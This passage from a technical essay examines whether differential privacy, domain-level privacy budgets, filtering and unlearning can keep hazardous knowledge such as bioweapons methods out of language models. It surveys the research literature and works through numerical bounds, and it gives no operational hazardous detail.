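If every user draws m examples from the same distribution, their averages differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as 1/√m. The interval can therefore be narrow and the noise small. Levy and colleagues show that the error due to privacy falls as 1/√m with the number of examples per user, and as 1/n with the number of users, n.

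When this method is applied to a corpus, the same step that makes grammar easy to learn also discards specialist knowledge. One grammatical pattern is the share of sentences in which the verb agrees with its subject. With 10,000 sentences from each domain, chance alone makes the domain averages differ by about half a percentage point at most, so the interval is narrow and the estimate accurate. But if a particular laboratory technique is mentioned in 30% of virology sentences and almost none elsewhere, the interval will lie close to zero, and step 3 will move virology's 30% down to the edge, discarding the specialised pattern.

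Levy and colleagues also prove a limit that matches the five-domain case. They consider n users who all hold copies of the same number, either +B or −B, and an algorithm that only has to determine which. The error is at least on the order of e^(−nε), even if every user has infinitely many examples. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm will often be wrong with five users, but this particular limit is negligible with 10,000.

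Two conditions weaken the comparison with language models. First, the good results assume that users are alike, and Levy and colleagues state that more examples per user bring no improvement when users' distributions are arbitrary. Domains differ by definition in subject matter, so the results support learning only what the domains' texts have in common. Second, the error due to privacy depends on the size of the model. For convex problems, it is proportional to √d/(n√m·ε), where d is the number of parameters. Going from a thousand parameters to a billion multiplies this error by a thousand unless the number of domains or the amount of text in each grows to compensate.

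Later work improves some of these rates. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) considers PAC learning, where an algorithm must find a rule from a given class that is right about nearly all new examples. For a wide range of such problems, the number of users required falls as 1/m, where m is the number of examples per user, whereas a general conversion from example-level methods gives only 1/√m. These faster rates mean that shared rules can be learned from fewer users, but any algorithm that satisfies the definition is still subject to the limits on what a single user can contribute.

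Levy and colleagues advise collecting more users rather than more examples from each user. A developer could follow this advice by dividing the same corpus into more, smaller domains, but this might split a hazardous subject across several of them. If the documents on bioweapons are spread over 20 domains with a budget of 0.1 each, their total budget is 2. Up to 37% of models trained with those documents could then pass an exam that 5% would pass without them. Larger domains give stronger protection, but they leave fewer domains from which a model can learn what the domains have in common.

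### Rare topics

Even if the model still learns grammar, it loses whatever it could learn only from a particular domain. This loss matters more if much of what people want from a model is specialised, and Feldman's paper makes the best-known argument that much of it is. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles, whose frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution. A few are very common, and many are so rare that the training data contains only one example of each.

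In Feldman's definition, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label correctly when the example is in the training data than when it is not. A single example might come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data, in which case memorising its label will help on future cases, or from one so rare that it will never appear again. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise both kinds of example to get close to the best possible accuracy.

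Feldman calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

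Differential privacy limits memorisation directly, so it loses some of the accuracy that memorisation provides. Feldman shows that, for ten classes, ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) has the same effect as preventing any example from raising the chance of a correct prediction by more than 50 percentage points. With 5,000 subpopulations, this limit adds 1.5 points to a minimum error of 1.8% when there are 50,000 examples, and 3.5 points to a minimum of 11.3% when there are 10,000. When one dataset contains a group of each size, the smaller group therefore loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger.

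He also cites image classifiers trained with and without privacy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without. On SVHN, a more varied set of photographed house numbers, it was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without. His theory would explain part of the gap, and he expects better techniques to close some of the rest.

Feldman's examples use a single data point as the privacy unit, so the tail consists of subpopulations with one or a few data points. He notes that group privacy extends the bound to larger subpopulations. A guarantee for every group of 10,000 documents makes the tail very long. Suppose a hundred million documents cover a million topics with Zipf frequencies, and ε is 0.00001 per document with δ = 0. About half the documents belong to topics with fewer than 10,000 documents. If the model could otherwise only guess the answer to a ten-way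 question about one of these topics, training on the topic's documents can raise its accuracy from 10% to at most 11%. Reaching 90% takes a total ε of 2.2, which requires 220,000 documents. Only the 31 largest topics have that many, and they account for 28% of the corpus.

This calculation covers only knowledge that the model cannot infer from other topics, and it depends on the Zipf distribution. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested whether Feldman's model fits real data, and its results on image classification supported the theory, according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on text and found that removing the most strongly memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially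 Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), a theoretical analysis of DP-SGD, describes the loss of accuracy as particularly severe on long-tailed data.

Protecting every domain may hurt performance on more than the rare cases themselves. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine memorised rare features to handle combinations it has never encountered, so a model that has not learned many small topics might also do worse on tasks that draw on several of them.

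In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) go further than Feldman by constructing tasks, including a version of next-symbol prediction, in which every sufficiently accurate algorithm must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of it is irrelevant to the task. According to the survey, it is unclear how far results from such settings apply to more typical datasets.

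The more recent *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) qualifies this conclusion for topics with many documents. It studies an algorithm that must recognise members of a cluster, which can stand for a topic. If the algorithm has a single example with d features, it must retain on the order of d bits about that example. With n examples, the requirement falls to about d/n, and in one version of the problem it almost vanishes once n passes roughly √d·log d. An algorithm with thousands of documents on a topic may therefore be able to learn the topic without retaining much about any one document, which makes document-level privacy much easier to reconcile with accuracy.

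More documents do not help in the same way when the guarantee covers the whole domain. Feldman and colleagues count only excess memorisation, which is what the model retains about its particular examples beyond the general pattern behind them. A domain budget also limits how much the model can learn of that pattern. If the general method for growing a pathogen appears in only one domain, a model that learns it from 10,000 documents could have almost no excess memorisation and still exceed a domain budget of 0.1.

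## Whether correlation between documents breaks the guarantee

Documents on the same topic repeat one another. If a paper reports the temperature at which a bacterium grows best, textbooks and lecture notes give the same figure, so someone who has read one of them can predict the figure in the others. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, and since 2011 researchers have disagreed about what that comparison guarantees when other records carry the same information. Some hold that the guarantee fails on correlated data, while others reply that it holds as stated but never covered what the critics want to protect.

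### The no-free-lunch theorem

The dispute began with a theorem in "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy", a 2011 paper by the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala. In the theorem, an attacker tries to guess the answer to a sensitive question about a database, such as whether Bob has a certain disease. The database is drawn at random from a distribution that the attacker knows. The question has m equally likely answers, so the attacker initially has a 1 in m chance of guessing correctly. The attacker then sees the output of the privacy procedure and guesses.

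The theorem requires the procedure to be only slightly useful. It assumes that there are m databases, each with a different answer to the sensitive question, whose outputs an observer can tell apart with probability at least 1 − γ. Under some distribution over databases, the attacker then wins with probability at least 1 − γ. The proof uses the distribution that gives each of those m databases probability 1/m and every other database probability zero. An attacker who recognises which database produced the output also knows the answer.

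For example, suppose that either all 1,000 people in a database, including Bob, have a disease or none of them do, with equal probability. Bob's own record changes the number of cases by at most one, so a curator who publishes that number at ε = 0.1 adds Laplace noise that typically shifts it by about 10. But an attacker can infer whether Bob has the disease by checking whether the published figure is above 500, and will be wrong roughly once in 10^22 attempts.

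Few diseases behave like this, but a definition that protects Bob's secret under every distribution must protect it under this one too, so it can allow hardly any useful output. In *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) summarizes the theorem for students: nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arise and what the attacker already knows.

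In a more realistic example from the 2011 paper, Bob lives with nine relatives, and the disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A curator adds Laplace noise to the number of cases at Bob's address and publishes the result, which is 12. That result is e^(10ε) times as likely if the household is ill as if it is healthy. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 148, so an attacker who started with even odds is now more than 99% sure that Bob is ill. Under the definition, changing Bob's record alone can change the likelihood of a result by a factor of at most 1.65.

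Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that hiding one record hides the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent. In their 2012 follow-up, they went further and said that differential privacy "assumes independence between records". Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace how later papers repeated the claim in increasingly strong forms.

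### Dependent differential privacy

*Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) used the criticism to develop an attack and a new definition. It starts with two records between 0 and 1, where the second is half the first plus half of a random number. A curator publishes their sum with Laplace noise at scale 1/ε. Changing the first record from 0 to 1 also raises the second by 0.5, so the sum rises by 1.5. For an attacker who knows the relationship, the privacy loss is therefore up to 1.5ε instead of ε.

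Liu and colleagues' attack used data from Gowalla, a social network whose members checked in at places they visited. The data covered 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 47,502 friendships between them. They sorted the users into eight clusters by the places they visited most, then released the cluster centres with Laplace noise. The attacker knew the locations of everyone except the target. For each place the target might frequent, the attacker calculated how well that place would explain the noisy centres, and gave more weight to places near the target's friends.

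The attacker began with 8.38 bits of uncertainty about the target. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who ignores friendships can gain at most ε in information. The attacker who used friendships gained more than ε. Even with the locations of only 3,500 other users, that attacker learned more than the one who ignored friendships.

However, the measured leak includes what the attacker could have worked out from friends' locations without the published centres, because the starting figure of 8.38 bits ignores friendships. Liu has acknowledged that the attacker's gain is above zero even at ε = 0, where the centres are pure noise and reveal nothing, because knowing the friendships is informative in itself. The experiment therefore shows that a person's friends reveal a lot about them, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the private release added.

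Dependent differential privacy keeps the limit of e^ε but applies it when one record changes and up to L − 1 others change with it. The simplest way to satisfy it is to multiply the noise by L, as if all L records were copies. Liu and colleagues reduce the noise with a dependence coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of records that measures how much a change in one affects the other. On the Gowalla clusters at ε = 0.9, their method reached nearly 80% accuracy, more than twice that of the simple method.

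For 5,000 documents that all state one fact, a coefficient of 1 multiplies the noise by 5,000, the same as dividing ε by 5,000 under the group privacy lemma. With a coefficient of 0.1 for every pair, the multiplier falls to about 501, which is about a tenth of the noise but still a huge amount. This method also requires knowing the coefficients. The guarantee still holds if they are overestimated, but it weakens if they are underestimated. Liu and colleagues concede that the coefficients are hard to calculate without a model of how the data arose, and nobody has such a model for the web.

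### What the definition promises

Mittal's blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* presented the attack to a wider audience in August 2016. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that the post was wrong to claim that differential privacy's guarantees require independent records. He wrote that differential privacy conceals the data that comes from each person, but not the data about each person. Independence is necessary only for a different, stronger guarantee, which protects a person's secret even when withholding their own data would no longer keep it secret.

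Mittal accepted the distinction but thought people need the stronger guarantee. Removing your genome from a database may not protect you if a close relative's remains, and engineers apply differential privacy to such data without checking whether correlations can reveal the secret they mean to protect. McSherry replied that the secret may come out, but not because of your contribution. He thought it was an ethical question whether you have the right to suppress a relative's genome to protect your own.

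McSherry also wrote two blog posts that month, which Tschantz and colleagues describe. He called the stronger goal "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten, and questioned whether it is privacy at all, since preventing inferences also prevents science. He suggested that people may be entitled to privacy only for data they own.

Vadhan draws the same distinction with an example similar to Dwork and Roth's, a study linking smoking to lung cancer. Others can infer a smoker's higher risk whether or not that smoker took part. He also states the promise in terms of belief. The probability an attacker assigns to anything about the dataset after seeing the output differs by at most 2ε from what it would have been if the procedure had run without your data. At ε = 0.1, that is at most 20 percentage points. This compares two attackers who have each seen an output, so it doesn't limit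 how much either learned from it.

The two sides are therefore discussing different things. Influence is the effect of particular documents on a model, and inference is what someone can conclude from the model, whichever documents it was trained on. Differential privacy limits influence. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Dwork stated in 2006 that bad disclosures could still occur under her definition, and she and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can rule out inference by an attacker with arbitrary background knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out much the same thing.

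*Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* tests the distinction on an example that critics have used. A company publishes how many employees it has at each salary level, with Laplace noise on every count. Years earlier, it had revealed the exact differences between the counts, for example that level 2 has ten more people than level 1. Each noisy count therefore gives a separate estimate of the number at level 1. With 200 levels and ε = 0.5, the average of these estimates rounds to the right number about 99% of the time. An attacker who knows every salary except Alice's can then work out that she is at level 1.

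If the company leaves Alice out of the level 1 count, or does not publish that count, the other 199 still give the answer. The disclosure happens because the old announcement tied her salary to everybody else's, not because her record was included.

### The causal reading

Tschantz and colleagues make "causing" precise. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer carries information about her.

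Tschantz and colleagues distinguish observing a value from setting it. If an analyst observes that Ada's answer is "positive", Byron's is more likely to be positive too, and both answers affect the published result, so the result's probabilities given each of Ada's possible answers can differ by more than a factor of e^ε. If an experimenter instead overwrites only Ada's answer in the database, Byron's stays the same, and the result's probabilities change by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely the two answers are related. They prove that this limit on the effect of setting a value, required for every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε. The same limit for observing a value follows only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the other records.

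The causal reading also shows that ε limits only the effect of changing one record, and that a fact about the world that produced several records can have a larger effect. If the experimenter could change Ada's genes instead of her answer, the change would affect the result through both her answer and Byron's, so the effect could be as large as 2ε.

The 2020 survey *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* still repeats the older view that differential privacy assumes independent data. The proof by Tschantz and colleagues shows that the mathematical guarantee doesn't require this assumption. The survey's claim is accurate only if "privacy" means protection from inference.

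### A fact stated in 5,000 documents

Suppose 5,000 documents in a corpus describe one method for growing a pathogen, and a developer trains with ε = 0.1 per document. Ignoring δ, removing any one of these documents changes the probability that the model learns the method by a factor of at most about 1.1. This bound would hold even if every model trained on the corpus learned the method, because a model would still learn it from the other 4,999 documents. The per-document guarantee therefore gives almost no information about whether the model learned the method.

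The same ε gives real protection when 5,000 documents each contain a different password found nowhere else. If a model trained without one of these documents has a one-in-a-million chance of outputting that document's password, training with the document raises the chance to at most 1.1 in a million, plus δ.

Correlation between documents does not change the group privacy guarantee. The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those full of copies, and does not depend on any probability distribution over documents. For a fixed group of k documents, the bound is kε whether they are copies or have nothing in common. With 5,000 documents and ε = 0.1, the bound is 500, which is useless in both cases.

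Correlation does affect how close a real procedure comes to that bound. With Gaussian noise, the shifts that documents cause add up in full when they point in the same direction, but much more slowly when they are perpendicular. Documents on one topic are likely to push the model in similar directions, so a developer has little reason to expect the bound to greatly overstate their combined effect.

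The developer can easily fix this for exact copies by deleting 4,999 of them, after which the guarantee for one document covers the fact. The salary company could do something similar by publishing a single noisy count and calculating the others from the known differences. Translations and paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies, and a set of documents that together imply the method without stating it is even harder to find.

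Someone worried about inference usually has no such control. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a differentially private model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A person who declines to take part gains almost nothing, because the model would work just as well on their photograph. To prevent the inference, they would have to persuade other people to stay out too. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the causal view suits one participant's decision, while the view based on inference suits the participants as a group.

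A developer makes the decision for the whole group. If all 5,000 documents form one privacy unit, a small domain budget limits their joint influence, however correlated they are. But they are also correlated with documents outside the unit. If nobody had ever discovered the method, the 5,000 documents would not exist, and neither would the news reports and vaccine papers that hint at it. The domain budget does not limit the influence of those hints, and experiments are needed to find out how much a model can recover from them.

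### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

Other definitions try to limit inference directly. To do so, they have to make the assumptions that the no-free-lunch theorem demands. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own proposal, called Pufferfish, asks the designer for a list of possible secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of distributions from which the data might come. For every distribution θ in Θ, every listed pair s and s′, and every output w, it requires

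Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ],

where X is a dataset drawn from θ. The same must hold with s and s′ exchanged. Seeing the output then changes the odds between the two secrets by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who started at 50% can reach at most 52.5%. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which everything about each record is secret and the records are independent.

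This promise is about inference, but it holds only if the real data come from one of the distributions in Θ. The loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the secret affects the output. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) notes that treating a correlated group as a single record requires unmanageable noise as the group grows, and that Pufferfish can add less when the records are only partly correlated. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) gives the first method that works for any choice of secrets and distributions. It sets the amount of noise by how far the true answer might have to move when the secret changes.

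For instance, suppose the secret is which of two solvents works in a particular synthesis, and 5,000 documents recommend solvent A if A works, but only 50 do if B works. To hide the secret, a published count of those documents needs noise at a scale of 4,950/ε, or 49,500 at ε = 0.1, which makes the count useless. A count of documents about beekeeping is the same either way and needs no noise. This is a clear advantage over a uniform limit on every document, which suppresses information about beekeeping as well as bioweapons. Counts of other chemistry documents fall between the two, and lose accuracy to the extent that they reveal which solvent works.

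Attribute privacy applies Pufferfish to summary facts about a dataset. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that wants to share statistics without revealing its mortality rate. The paper covers protecting both the rate among patients in the data and the underlying risk in the population they were sampled from. The designer has to name the sensitive attribute, choose the function that summarises it, and describe how it relates to the other attributes. A statistic that closely follows mortality, such as days spent in intensive care, then needs a lot of noise, while one unrelated to mortality needs little.

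Under distribution privacy, the designer names pairs of distributions, and the output must be almost equally likely whichever distribution in a pair produced the data. Yusuke Kawamoto and Takao Murakami introduced it in 2019 for single records in location services, and *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) extends it to entire datasets. According to that paper, distribution privacy requires known conditional distributions only for the sensitive properties, whereas the version of attribute privacy for underlying risks requires them for all the attributes.

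A designer can easily list the possible values of a single number, such as a mortality rate, but it is much harder to do this for the contents of a technical field. Under Pufferfish, the designer would have to write down each hazardous fact with plausible false alternatives, and estimate what the web would look like if each alternative were true. Only an expert could write this list, the list would itself be dangerous, and it would not protect any fact the expert had missed. It would also omit practical skill, such as knowing why a culture has failed, because such skill has no obvious set of alternatives.

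Distribution privacy can express the field as one yes-or-no property, whether anyone on the web has written about bioweapons. It compares the distribution of corpora from the actual web with the distribution from a web where nobody has ever written about them. Requiring nearly the same models from both gives the domain-budget inequality, averaged over possible corpora. This is stricter in principle than a comparison with D∖G, because the imagined web would also lack the hints in news reports and vaccine papers. But nobody can sample from that web, and the nearest available substitute is D∖G, the real corpus with the bioweapons documents deleted.

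The loss of accuracy is also much the same as under a domain budget. Models trained on the two kinds of corpus must get almost the same results even on tests where they would otherwise differ, including tests of harmless microbiology that only the bioweapons documents cover. But the designer has to specify only which documents belong to the domain, not the facts in them, and the requirement does not restrict what a model learns about beekeeping from documents in both kinds of corpus.

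## Protecting one named domain

A guarantee that covers every domain keeps specialist knowledge of beekeeping and tax law out of the model along with the hazardous material. A developer who worries only about biological weapons can name that domain, protect its documents, and train on everything else without restriction. The domain-budget inequality can be applied to a single domain, because it compares training on D with training on D∖G for one particular G. Privacy researchers have proposed several definitions that protect only part of a dataset, and leaving that part out satisfies some of these definitions but not others.

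### Definitions that cover only some records

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) uses a policy function that labels each record sensitive or non-sensitive. The usual differential privacy inequality then applies only when a sensitive record is replaced with another record, so the output may reveal anything about non-sensitive records.

Deleting the sensitive records does not satisfy this definition. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a building that tracks its occupants, where the smokers' lounge is the only sensitive location. If the system reports where Bob is except when he is in the lounge, a missing report reveals that he is there. To prevent this "exclusion attack", an algorithm must sometimes withhold non-sensitive records too. Their algorithm releases each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at ε = 1 and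 9.5% at ε = 0.1.

For a training corpus, that would mean discarding nine-tenths of the harmless documents at ε = 0.1 to hide which documents the developer considered hazardous. A developer doesn't need to hide this, and may even want to announce that the model never saw papers on bioweapons.

Other definitions are closer to what the developer wants. Personalised differential privacy gives each record its own ε, which can be infinite for harmless records. Doudalis and colleagues criticise it because deleting the sensitive records satisfies it. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers an agency that searches a social network for terrorists or infected people while protecting everyone else's contacts. Two networks are neighbours only if they have the same protected and targeted people and differ in one protected person's contacts. The definition does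 not hide who belongs to which group. With hazardous documents in place of protected people, it is close to a guarantee for one named domain.

*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea within a document. A policy function marks individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as private. Training then alternates between ordinary steps on the unmarked tokens and DP-SGD steps on the marked ones. This would suit a paper that is harmless apart from one paragraph. *Domain Private Transformers for Multi-Domain Dialog Systems* (2023) builds on the same policy functions for chat systems that cover several subjects.

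Shi and colleagues tested their selective method on Wikipedia articles, with every digit marked as private. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 61 without privacy, 306 when DP-SGD covered everything, and 160 with the selective method. Both private models had an ε of about 4.9. The selective method avoided more than half of the increase in perplexity caused by full DP-SGD. It avoided much less of the increase on simulated customer-service conversations, where the corresponding perplexities were 3.1, 11.8 and 10.4.

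### A budget of zero is exclusion

Suppose that M deletes G from whatever data it receives and then runs an ordinary training procedure A. Given D, it returns A(D∖G). Given D∖G, it finds nothing to delete and again returns A(D∖G). For every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D∖G) ∈ S],

so M satisfies the domain-budget inequality with ε_G = 0 and δ = 0, without any clipping or noise.

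Conversely, if a procedure satisfies the inequality with both numbers at zero, it produces every kind of model equally often with and without G, so the developer could have deleted G first and gotten the same results.

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) argues that selective differential privacy needs a policy function that finds every secret, and that anyone who has such a function can instead use it to mask the secrets and get ε = 0. In the paper's experiments, masking with a perfect filter matched the perplexity of ordinary training because it required no noise.

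A positive budget can therefore only let some of G's content back in. At a budget of 0.1 and δ = 0, that is at most 0.14 bits, which is too little to be of much use.

### When a positive budget could help

Shi and colleagues defend differential privacy as an alternative to deletion, arguing that ε can be adjusted while deletion is all or nothing. That flexibility might matter when G contains harmless material or when nobody is sure which documents belong in it, and both problems are common with hazardous knowledge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unlearning a concept is much harder to define than unlearning a data point, partly because developers want to remove knowledge of bioweapons but keep knowledge of biology and virology.

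A budget for the whole of G limits everything in it equally, including harmless material. If half of G consists of useful vaccine papers, a budget of 1 still allows only 1.44 bits from all of G, so the developer would lose almost nothing more by deleting G.

A budget for each document, which is ordinary document-level privacy, can help if the hazardous content is rare. Suppose 50,000 virology papers use the same standard laboratory methods, and one of them, nobody knows which, contains a dangerous detail found nowhere else. Deleting all 50,000 would also remove the methods. With ε = 0.1 per paper, including the dangerous paper can make its detail at most 1.1 times as likely to appear in the model's output. The privacy loss for all the papers together can reach 5,000, which is easily enough for the model to learn the methods they share. The protection fails if the detail appears in several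 dozen of the papers.

The conclusion is similar when labels are uncertain. Suppose a classifier gives each of 50,000 documents a 5% chance of being hazardous, so that about 2,500 probably are. Keeping the total privacy loss for those 2,500 within 0.1 requires ε = 0.00004 per document. The loss for all 50,000 is then at most 2, and the model can learn at most 2.9 bits from them. Deleting them all would therefore lose little more information than adding noise. Adding noise is worthwhile only when the developer expects very few hazardous documents among many useful ones.

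### Filtering first and adding noise for the rest

A good filter leaves a few hazardous documents scattered through a large harmless corpus. It seems natural to delete the documents the filter finds and use differential privacy for those it misses.

Zhao and colleagues developed this combination for secrets such as phone numbers, and call it confidentially redacted training. It has four steps.

1. Replace repeated sentences with a mask, keeping only the first copy.
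2. Mask everything that an ordinary filter recognises as secret.
3. Use a second, much more cautious filter to separate text that is almost certainly clean from text that might still hold a secret.
4. Train normally on the clean text and with DP-SGD on the rest, including every passage that contains a mask.

They prove that the loss for a group of secrets is then the sum of ε over only the secrets the first filter missed, provided the second filter catches them. The allowance δ still grows exponentially with that sum, as in the group privacy lemma.

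To test the method, they planted ten invented ID numbers in the training data, 20 times each, and checked how highly the finished model ranked each one among all six-digit numbers. Masking alone prevented leaks only when the filter caught every number. Selective differential privacy had the same weakness, because it adds no noise for secrets that its policy function has not marked. The combined method leaked almost nothing, even when the filter missed half of the secrets. However, its first step removes only exact copies, so it would reduce 20 identical sentences to one but keep 20 differently worded accounts of the same laboratory method.

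Suppose G contains 100,000 documents from a hazardous domain. A filter that finds 99% of them (99% recall) leaves 1,000 in the corpus, and one with 99.99% recall leaves 10. Suppose the developer then trains on the remaining corpus with ε = 2 and δ = 10^−10 for each sequence of tokens, and each document fills only one sequence. (Long papers fill several, which would make the results worse.) The linear term kε is then 2,000 for the first filter and 20 for the second.

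With a loss of 2,000, the factor is about 10^869, and at this δ the guarantee became vacuous at 13 documents. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit what the model can learn from the 1,000 documents together. It still protects each document separately, so the model becomes at most 7.4 times as likely to output a figure that appears in only one of them.

With a loss of 20, the factor is about 485 million and the allowance has grown to 0.008. The bound is below 1 only for things that a model trained without the 10 documents would do less than about twice in a billion attempts. Reciting a long random string is that rare, so it could happen in at most about 0.8% of training runs. The bound doesn't limit passing the pathogen examination, because one model in a thousand would pass it without the documents. By the packing argument, the model could reliably learn about 30 bits from the 10 documents,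 enough to pick one recipe out of a billion.

The linear term may be too pessimistic for noise like DP-SGD's. But if the guarantee for one document came from a single addition of Gaussian noise, 10 documents could still raise the pass rate from 0.1% to nearly 60%, even under the more precise Gaussian analysis.

The table shows how good the filter has to be. The third column gives the highest pass rate the lemma allows at ε = 2, starting from one in a thousand. The last column gives the ε per document that would keep all the missed documents within a domain budget of 0.1.

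| Recall | Documents missed | Highest pass rate at ε = 2 | ε needed for a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | no limit | 0.0001 |
| 99.99% | 10 | no limit | 0.01 |
| 99.997% | 3 | 40% | 0.033 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1% | any |

At ε = 2, the noise gives a useful limit only if the filter misses at most three documents in 100,000, and at that miss rate the filter already provides nearly all the protection.

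Zhao and colleagues also give a formula that produces a much more reassuring number. For one secret drawn at random, which the filter misses with probability γ, the loss is ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). With γ = 1% and ε = 2, the loss is 0.06. The formula is correct, but it averages over the chance that the filter caught the secret. A developer with 100,000 hazardous documents can be nearly certain that the filter missed many of them, and the model trains on all the ones it missed.

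Lowering ε to 0.01 would bring 10 missed documents within budget, but the noise would affect all the text it covers. The second filter limits that damage by confining the noise to documents it flags as possibly hazardous. Suppose it flags two million, including the 10. At ε = 0.01 per document, the 10 have a combined privacy loss of at most 0.1, while the two million together can have a loss of 20,000. With δ = 0, the model can learn up to about 29,000 bits (3.6 kilobytes) from the two million, and a positive δ may allow more. Deleting them all would reduce the loss for the 10 to zero and give up only that small gain. This is the best case for the combination, and it assumes the second filter misses nothing, since a hazardous document in the "clean" part has no protection.

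### Untraining and unlearning

The documents that a filter misses also separate two goals that researchers have often called by the same name. Triantafillou and colleagues start with a list S of examples that someone wants to remove. They write S^full for all the training examples that express the underlying concept, whether or not anyone has listed them. If A(D) is the trained model, the two goals have different targets:

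- **Untraining** should produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖S), trained without the listed examples.
- **Unlearning** should produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖S^full), trained without any example of the concept.

Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when the list is complete, but their results can differ greatly when it is not. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise circles and stars, and a list containing two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because the data contains many others, but fails on the star, because the data contained few stars. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

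In the filtering example, S is the 99,000 documents that the filter found and S^full is all 100,000. Deleting S before training achieves perfect untraining, with ε = 0. Relative to the target for unlearning, the same model still has the influence of the 1,000 documents that the filter missed, which accounts for the loss of 2,000.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at a small ε, untraining one document on growing a pathogen requires no change to the model, but unlearning the concept requires a large change, because training without any of the thousands of such documents would have produced a very different model.

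Testing a model with membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a given document was in the training data, can also mislead a developer. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test for every listed document and still know the subject. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when given only some of the corrupted examples.

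Their definition of unlearning applies only if the concept corresponds to an identifiable set of training examples, a limit that matters for hazardous domains. They note that edge detection in images may come from many different examples, with no natural S^full. A particular recipe for a toxin probably has an S^full, even if nobody can list it completely. The ability to work out why a cell culture has died probably doesn't, since a model could learn it from brewing guides, veterinary textbooks and student forums. For that ability there is no D∖G to compare with, so neither exclusion nor a domain budget has a clear meaning.

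Some overlap remains even for specific content. Rando and colleagues observe that a model may know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from encyclopedia articles and reviews without having trained on the books. Anyone defining S^full would have to decide whether to include a review.

### How many deletions a privacy guarantee can cover

If the developer does have a complete list, a private model can still cover only so many documents before it becomes much less accurate. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) calls this limit the deletion capacity. It is the largest number of records that people can ask to delete, even if they choose the worst possible set, while the average error on new data stays within a set amount α of the best achievable error.

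The limit that Huang and Canonne give for private training on convex problems follows from group privacy. To cover m records with a total loss of ε, each record may have a loss of only about ε/m, which takes m times as much noise. With n training records and d parameters, the error due to noise is then roughly m√(d·log(1/δ))/(nε). Setting this equal to α and solving for m gives their formula,

m ≈ nεα / √(d·log(1/δ)).

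For a corpus of a hundred million documents and a model with a billion parameters, with ε = 1, δ = 10^−10 and α = 0.01, the capacity is about 7 documents, ignoring the constant factor. At ε = 0.1 it is below one. To cover a domain of 10,000 documents at ε = 1, the developer would need a corpus of about 150 billion documents. These figures are only a rough guide for language models, but the capacities are far too small to cover a domain.

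Huang and Canonne describe the deletion guarantee of differential privacy as a bonus for developers who have already accepted the loss of accuracy for the sake of privacy. They do not recommend differential privacy as a way to delete data.

Methods designed for deletion can cover more because they know which records to remove. Sekhari and colleagues' method estimates how the model would change without the listed records, makes that change, and adds only enough noise to hide the error in the estimate. When m is a small fraction of n, this error is of order (m/n)², much smaller than the effect of the records themselves. The capacity becomes proportional to

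n√ε / (d·log(1/δ))^(1/4).

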